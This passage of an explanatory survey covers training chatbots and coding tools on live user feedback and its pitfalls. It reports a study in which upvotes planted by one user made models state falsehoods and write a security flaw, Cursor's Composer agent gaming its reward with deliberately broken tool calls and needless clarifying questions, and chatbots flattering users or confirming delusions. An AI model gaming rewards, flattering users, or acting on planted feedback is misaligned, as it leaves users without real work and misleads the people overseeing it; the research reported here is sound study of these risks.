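Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to repeat themselves, while an honest user who makes one odd choice usually has an otherwise good record. But every filter made results worse against the second kind of troll. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the checking model had no evidence against the trolls' labels.

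A reward model trained on 94,428 real user ratings of BlenderBot agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time, and filtering out unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings brought it to just 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which favours the models trained on their judgements.

Xu and colleagues then used a reward model to label many more of the chatbot's replies, trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones, and released the result as BlenderBot 3x. The share of replies that evaluators judged good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. Live users supplied the conversations behind this improvement, but crowdworkers did much of the judging. In tests on a smaller version, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model, did not significantly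 improve the chatbot.

### Planting false facts with upvotes

Trolls may only want to cause trouble, but an attacker could try to make the chatbot repeat a specific claim. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate replies but could not write the replies or change the training data. The attacker got the model to state a chosen falsehood in some of its replies, then rated those replies up.

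When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were of this kind, the model trained with KTO chose a false statement about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the attack.

The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a success rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the falsehood. If they are right, a large user base offers less protection than one would expect.

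The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a chatbot does. It mostly reverted to its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were planted, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. The exception was code, where the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its programs after training on 200 planted ratings, perhaps because it could already write insecure code and needed little training to do so more often. Training with DPO instead of KTO gave smaller effects, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

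All these experiments used open models with about seven billion parameters and a public dataset in place of real users' ratings. Commercial developers may limit how many ratings they count from one account, or notice hundreds of votes on one odd subject. Hillel and colleagues could not test such safeguards. They warned major providers before publishing.

### Raters who exaggerate

A user can distort training by exaggerating a preference, without lying about facts. Suppose five users rate how formal a chatbot should be, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer uses the average, the chatbot's formality is set to 5. The user who wants 7 can answer 17, which raises the average to 7. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 5 and the user gains nothing by exaggerating.

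Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic rater can make existing training methods produce a badly misaligned policy. They also proved that any method that gives raters no reason to misreport must do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. Their own method, based on a cautious median, leaves raters some incentive to misreport, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and ratings grow, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

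Researchers were still working on defences in 2026. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) deals with attackers who reverse the recorded preferences used in DPO. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is in Community Notes, a system in which volunteers rate notes that add context to social media posts. In one test, the researchers corrupted the ratings of 1,000 of the 172,780 active raters, so that some voted by ideology, some voted at random, and some rated every note helpful. Given one honest rater and one corrupted rater, the method ranked the honest one as more reliable 96% of the time.

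That method benefits from having many people rate the same note, and the test included only raters with at least 50 past ratings. Most chatbots lack this advantage because conversations are mostly private, each reply usually has one reader, and most readers never click a feedback button. To check raters against one another, a developer would have to show the same reply to several people, as developers already do in paid annotation.

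## Inferring approval from what users say and do next

Most users never press a feedback button, but nearly all of them do something after a reply, such as pasting in the code, asking again, buying a product or closing the window. Software can record these actions for far more replies than users rate. But people act for their own reasons, so a developer has to guess what an action reveals about the reply before it.

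The usual assumption is that users intervene to get a better reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to individual users, assumes that a user's intervention leads on average to a reply they like more. Not every intervention does, because a new message may simply continue the task. Other signals don't always indicate dissatisfaction either.

| What the user does | Usual reading | Why it can mislead |
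|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggested line of code | Approval | The line was wrong, but quicker to correct than to type from scratch |
| Leaves an edit in the code | Approval | Nobody has run or reread that part of the code yet |
| Asks the question again in other words | Disapproval | The first answer was good and helped the user see what they needed to ask |
| Buys a recommended product | Approval | The shopper had already decided to buy it |

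### Training on accepted suggestions

The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the Tab model on these decisions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

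Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter that predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones. Cursor instead trained the model that makes the suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

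$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A developer could set any other threshold c by using 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training rule is a policy gradient, as in COACH, and it needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model. Each update changes the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases the new version to users and collects new decisions from them, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

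The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If they had accepted 25% of suggestions before, they would now ignore 54 for every 75 they used to ignore. That makes the tool less annoying, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

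### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on request. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of Composer's training uses simulated tasks, in environments that copy real sessions as closely as possible. In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so they added training on real users.

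Each round starts with billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and a training program uses them to adjust the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even with such recent data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a lot of data. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

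Cursor tested the method by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the new version, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied messages, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%. The first two measures, like the video recommender's watch time, are close to what training rewards, so they are weak evidence that users were better off.

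Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by sending instructions known as tool calls, and Cursor's program used to discard any example that contained an incorrectly written call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began to send deliberately broken calls, so it never received a bad reward for those tasks. Training can produce this habit without ever rewarding a broken call, because each penalty for a genuine attempt that fails makes genuine attempts less likely and the alternatives more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

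The second hack was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then earns −0.2 on average, so a question scores better even if the request was clear. Tab's reward has the same structure but does little harm, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, while a Composer user who gets a needless question is left without the work they asked for. Cursor's monitoring showed the share of edits falling steeply, and the team changed the reward to stop the decline.

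### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real users, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users want working code, so they object when the model cheats, and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

This is a good argument about failures that users notice. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a broken tool call can see that nothing has happened. But the reward must also reflect the user's objection, or staff must learn of it. In both of Cursor's examples the reward didn't reflect the objection, so the habits could grow, and monitoring revealed the excess of questions. Staff can monitor simulated training as well. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments,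 or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to discourage such habits.

The argument fails when users don't notice the problem, such as a security hole in a login page that otherwise works. Users keep the edit, every signal is positive, and training makes similar code more likely. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If someone finds the hole a month later, Cursor could have released more than 140 new versions by then.

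Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it must be better. That is true, but it doesn't establish that the reward captures what users want. They expect feedback to become clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a finished result instead of a single edit, though users may also find a day's work harder to check.

### What users keep and what they buy

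The code a programmer ends up with can show what a rejected suggestion should have been, while the rejection alone shows only that something was wrong with it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes using such code to train a completion tool at Tencent that has more than 10,000 daily users. When the tool receives a request, a program records the text just before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between them until the programmer goes to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats that code as the right answer. Because the code may run to many lines by then, a language model trims it to the piece the programmer needed first. Further checks remove invalid code and passwords. Some examples have an empty answer, to teach the tool when to suggest nothing.

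They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to reproduce 50,000 of these answers. Over five months, as they improved the method, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new one's. The share of all code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so the new model may also have made fewer or shorter suggestions.

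Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround. It may also contain the tool's own mistakes. If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing the fault, the model trains on that mistake as if it were the right answer.

Purchases seem a more serious sign of approval, because they cost money. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a shopping assistant on about 6,300 conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that had ended in a purchase. The assistant ranked the products that a search had found, and its reward depended on the position k of the product the shopper had bought:

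$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \quad \text{for } k \le 10$$

The assistant scores 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.63 for ranking it second, 0.29 for tenth, and 0 for anything outside the top ten. After training, it ranked the purchased product first in 41.1% of test conversations, up from 26.8%.

However, these shoppers made their choices while talking to the assistant JD.com was already using. The reward therefore favours whatever that assistant led people to buy, even if another product would have suited them better. Shoppers who gave up and bought nothing had no influence on this part of the training.

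### Grading the next message

Written replies can explain what was wrong, but a program has to interpret them before learning from them, as *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out. The simplest method is the word search in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, which counts "incorrect" or "redo" as −1 and "thanks" or "continue" as up to +1, and reduces the score if the user has changed the subject.

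A language model can take the meaning of the user's next message into account. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used one to classify the messages that followed 10,000 replies in WildChat. It labelled 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. To find more approval, they counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, although people also ask questions when an answer is unclear. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive when the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 examples, graded from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction.

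Their reward model estimates how likely the grade y is to exceed each of the first three levels, and adds up the results:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the model's predicted average grade. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a fixed scale, so developers can compare it across prompts.

On a hard test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones in a more appealing style, the eight-billion-parameter version chose the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a much larger reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. On a broader benchmark, however, the larger model scored 95.1% and the smaller one 86.0%. Peng and colleagues also found that the reward model improved when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users.

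User complaints were a poor guide to whether a refusal was right, because people often object when a chatbot correctly declines a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints and correct the labels, which changed only 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. These corrections raised the share of cases in which the four-billion-parameter reward model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also made it too cautious with harmless requests, where its preference for the helpful reply fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

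Praise can also mislead. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people test chatbots against each other. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go on. Feedback was also hard to identify, and a language model that labelled every message in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither was right only 55% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, since Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found most of the positive and negative labels correct.

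### Using a complaint as a hint

Grading also throws away most of what the user wrote. "Too long" and "wrong year" might both get a score of 2. A developer can instead show the complaint to a language model, have it write a better reply, and train the chatbot to give that reply the first time.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search about 149,000 WildChat conversations for signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It found such signs in 12.8% of them, and its labels agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, such as a more concise answer, and wrote a new reply to match. The researchers paired the new replies with those that had drawn complaints, producing 20,281 comparisons for DPO.

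Training on these comparisons raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies. But Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on comparisons that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback, so most of the improvement was possible without the complaints. For another model, Qwen 2, using the complaints lowered the score slightly when GPT-4 wrote the replies (39.4%, against 40.6% without them) and raised it when Qwen 2 wrote its own (42.6% against 38.3%).

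Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the complaints themselves help. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had drawn complaints in WildChat, once given only the user's request and once given the request, the original reply and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of rewrites. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench of longer, harder requests from real users.

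| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Rewritten from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

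Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the language models that judge such tests. They planted errors in good answers and asked a large and a small model to improve the answers. Feedback that explained the error raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one. Complaints from real conversations raised it from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

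They then took the real cases where only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked another language model which reply was better. It chose the corrected reply in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Judges seemed to favour improvements in style. They were also less accurate on errors that a model could not fix without help, so they may miss what the user contributed.

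This weakens the evidence against learning from complaints, because a language model scored Liu and colleagues' benchmarks too. The question is still open, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested single revisions and did no training. Their automatic check of whether a reply had fixed the problem also agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

### Deciding what to learn from a complaint

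Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out about half of the real complaints because those complaints wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that pasta recipes should be vegan by default. Training on rewritten replies can also teach a model changes that nobody asked for. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a model correcting one fact may reorganise the whole reply, and training then copies the new organisation too.

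The JD.com shopping assistant learned from written feedback without rewriting anything. Zhang and colleagues used two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student writes a reply from what the assistant knew at the time. The teacher also gets the shopper's next message and, at each of the reply's N words, assigns new probabilities to the possible next words. Training reduces the average difference between the two copies:

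$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{KL}\left(p_j^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_j^{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

If the shopper complained about slow delivery, the teacher assigns more probability to words about delivery times, and the student learns to do the same before the shopper complains. The method corrects every word, whereas a purchase provides one number for a whole conversation.

After this training, the assistant's new replies resolved 60.1% of complaints, up from 54.7%, but it put the purchased product first about as often as before. Training on purchases and then on messages gave the best results, with 60.2% of complaints resolved and the purchased product put first 42.1% of the time.

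A language model judged whether a reply had resolved the complaint, and one published example suggests that it could be too generous. A shopper wanted clothes that would arrive the same day, and the original assistant offered sets marked for next-day delivery. The trained assistant recommended sets from two of those brands and mentioned 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the problem as solved, though the example doesn't show that these clothes could arrive that day. The shopper had left after the original offer without replying or buying, which the researchers treated as complete rejection. That was plausible here, but shoppers also leave to think about a purchase.

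Li and colleagues tried to limit how broadly each piece of feedback is applied. Their program splits a user's follow-up message into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part counts as a fix if every fully correct reply would have to address it, as with a factual error, and as an optional refinement if only some correct replies would, as with a request for a cooking analogy. The program learns nothing from the rest, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

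Fixes change the model's default behaviour, through a method much like the one for the shopping assistant. Refinements train a second component, which takes the finished reply and either leaves it alone or suggests a change. In real conversations, only 19% of the parts were fixes, while 43% were refinements and 38% contained nothing to learn from. With one 14-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 65.9% to 69.7%. When refinements changed the default behaviour too, accuracy was 67.6%.

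The gain on new requests from real users was only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues think it was small partly because real feedback is less useful than simulated feedback. They rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97.0% of tasks and real users in 50.4%. Methods tested only on simulated users, such as the word-scoring program, may therefore do worse with real users.

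### Signals people do not choose to send

People also react without meaning to communicate. A camera can record a frown and a microphone a change in tone, and a program can turn either into a reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews similar work on brain activity. About 200 milliseconds after a person makes or sees an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic change in voltage, which a training program can treat as criticism. Other brain activity at the same moment makes this signal hard to isolate. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements to score chatbot replies. Its reward model needs these movements as input, so it can't score a reply that no one has looked at. Involuntary reactions are hard to fake, but they are no easier to interpret than deliberate ones.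 A patient may frown because a medical chatbot has correctly told them bad news, and a program that treats the frown as criticism would train the chatbot to avoid such news.

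## Why users approve of answers that do not serve them

Approval can mislead even when the user means every click and the software interprets it correctly. For example, a patient who dislikes a correct diagnosis might well have liked a false reassurance. People like to hear that they are right, and they usually rate an answer before they have seen its results. They can also want something and wish they didn't.

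### Raters' preference for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters preferred replies that agreed with the user, using 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early chatbot. A language model labeled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthfulness.

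Another test used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Each prompt had truthful replies and a false one that agreed with the user, which a program had picked from 4,096 attempts as the most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

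Any preference the crowdworkers showed for false replies over bare corrections is weaker evidence that people like being agreed with than it seems. A bare correction gives no reasons, so they might have preferred any fuller answer. They were also judging replies to someone else's misconception, so the false reply wasn't flattering them. If they chose it, its arguments had probably persuaded them.

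Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right, which earlier work had often failed to distinguish. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it, in three collections of human choices. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply agreed more strongly than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less strongly.

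| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters have a modest overall preference for agreement. When two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appears where agreement is right, which counts against the idea that raters reward flattery wherever they find it.

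Chatbot Arena is the exception, and it is also the collection most like live feedback. Members of the public compare replies on its open website, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. It also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want agreement most when the claim is their own and matters to them. However, the two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable reply may sometimes have won for another reason.

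Even a small preference matters because training can enlarge it. A reward model trained on many examples in which the user is right may also learn to reward agreement in general.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal conflicts are a good place to look for harm from models agreeing with users, because the user tells only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour to eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Most of these models were released in 2024 or 2025, so current rates may differ.

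The right human comparison is open to dispute. Meng questioned the method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, and the researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

The effect on users doesn't depend on that baseline. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. Reddit's readers had sided against the person in their position, but the participants didn't know this. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour.

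Support made participants more certain that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat. It made them less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

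Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the supportive chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Training on any of these ratings would teach the chatbot to make people less likely to apologize.

Participants often described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair. Stanford University's account of the study (2026) suggests that flattery is hard to notice because the models rarely tell users outright that they are right. For example, one user asked whether they were wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The reply called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Labelling the source of a reply did not help much either. Participants who believed that a reply came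 from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the live chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some participants who had behaved well must have talked to the critical version. Their undeserved guilt, rather than overconfidence in the other group, could therefore explain part of the 10% difference in willingness to make amends.

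*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants rated an objective version of a chatbot lowest for respect, at 3.66 on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But the unmodified chatbot had the highest average ratings for satisfaction and trust. Users may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra flattery, although the unmodified chatbot was already quite sycophantic. The number of messages people exchanged with each version hardly differed, so a developer who tracked only conversation length would have missed these differences in ratings.

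### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

An answer can also please a user but leave them worse off later, after they have rated it. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks. The assistant might lead a user to a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, for instance by scripting every message to a partner.

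Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same search to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

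| What the conversation contained | Share of ratings that were thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had taken on a moral judgement or acted against their own values | Well below average |

The last row covers people who let Claude speak for them. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

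The rows of the table describe different conversations, so they don't show the same people liking an answer and later regretting it. The lower rows are also partly circular. The program identified harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Similarly, it identified false beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The first row doesn't have this problem, and its pattern held in every subject area the researchers checked. It still can't show that users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because nobody offered them one.

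A higher discount factor would not solve the problem, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to say so. Developers could ask people again once the consequences are known, which is the idea behind hindsight feedback.

### Two selves and one record of clicks

Regret takes time to set in, but people can also want to stop doing something even as they keep doing it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, although the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away.

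In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open an app, and gets an average value v from each item it wants to see. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, an item makes it want to continue, and the user moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide.

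A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough and gains nothing more, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{use} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

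The reflective self can foresee all this and avoids the app if expected welfare is negative. Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and that the platform gradually shifts to content with a stronger hook.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

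Every change appears to succeed until the one that makes the user quit. Use peaks just before that, at p = 10/11, where the average session is 20 items long and worth nothing to the user. The platform could also have doubled sessions from 10 items to 20 by finding content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with q = 0.95 and no hook, and welfare would then be 20. Because session length is the same in both cases, the platform can't use it to tell which kind of improvement it has made.

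The platform in this model wants users to be happy and assumes that people do more of what they like. That assumption can still mislead it when users have no impulsive self. If q rises to 0.95 but v falls to 1.3, sessions again double to 20 items while welfare drops from 10 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over ten messages would have the same effect, and a developer who counts continued conversation as approval, as Meta did for its chatbot characters, would reward it.

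Maximising engagement still comes close to maximising welfare if little of the content has a strong hook and the items are about equally valuable. A platform could look for overuse by asking users how long they had meant to stay. At p = 0.8 in the table, users meant to see 10 items and saw 14.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's feed had drifted from what its users wanted. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger and so on. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the ranking had chosen for each person, before that person saw them. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed.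 Participants then judged all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Users liked the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more overall than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political posts, they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts that the ranking chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier too. Across all posts, the ranking also chose more that attacked the other political side, and its choices left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed of the newest posts, even though the ranking chose political posts that users said they wanted less.

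People slightly preferred what the ranking gave them, so the overall result is better for engagement than the chip bowl example might suggest. The comparison also measures the damage at only one moment. If people had already learned from the ranking to write angry posts, those posts would appear in both feeds.

Stated preferences are another proxy for V, with different faults from clicks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts by what that person said they wanted to see, and took the top ten. This ranking was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The small pool may explain part of this result, because it may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

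### When a user's choice should stand

Users could fairly object that an adult who enjoys a warm chatbot or an evening of silly videos hasn't made a mistake just because a researcher would have chosen differently. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't show, that the preferences people have on reflection are their actual ones. But people can be too strict with themselves when they reflect, and in surveys they may report what they think they ought to want.

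*Who's in Charge?* gives this objection some weight, acknowledging that high ratings for risky conversations could reflect a robust human desire to defer. It does not treat deference as harmful in itself, and it warns that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower the user, even with good intentions. A developer who disregards certain thumbs-ups risks disempowering users in a similar way.

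People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

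Users who want to feel understood, and choose an answer that makes them feel that way, have not chosen badly. This weakens the case for overruling them. It also weakens the case for training on their choice as if it were a judgment of the advice, which would be the developer's mistake.

The objection is weaker when users misunderstand the answer they are getting. Many of the participants who called a flattering chatbot objective presumably thought they had received an impartial opinion. Telling them it was not impartial would leave the choice with them. The objection is also weaker when the answer harms someone else, such as the friend who never gets an apology. V is the value to the user and doesn't include that harm, so a developer who cares about it needs a reason beyond the user's own good.

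### A changed mind or a misled one

A user who leaves a conversation with a new opinion may have learned something or been fooled, and would press thumbs-up in either case. Regret is some evidence that the user was fooled, though people also regret sound decisions that turn out badly. A lack of regret is much weaker evidence that the user was not fooled. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

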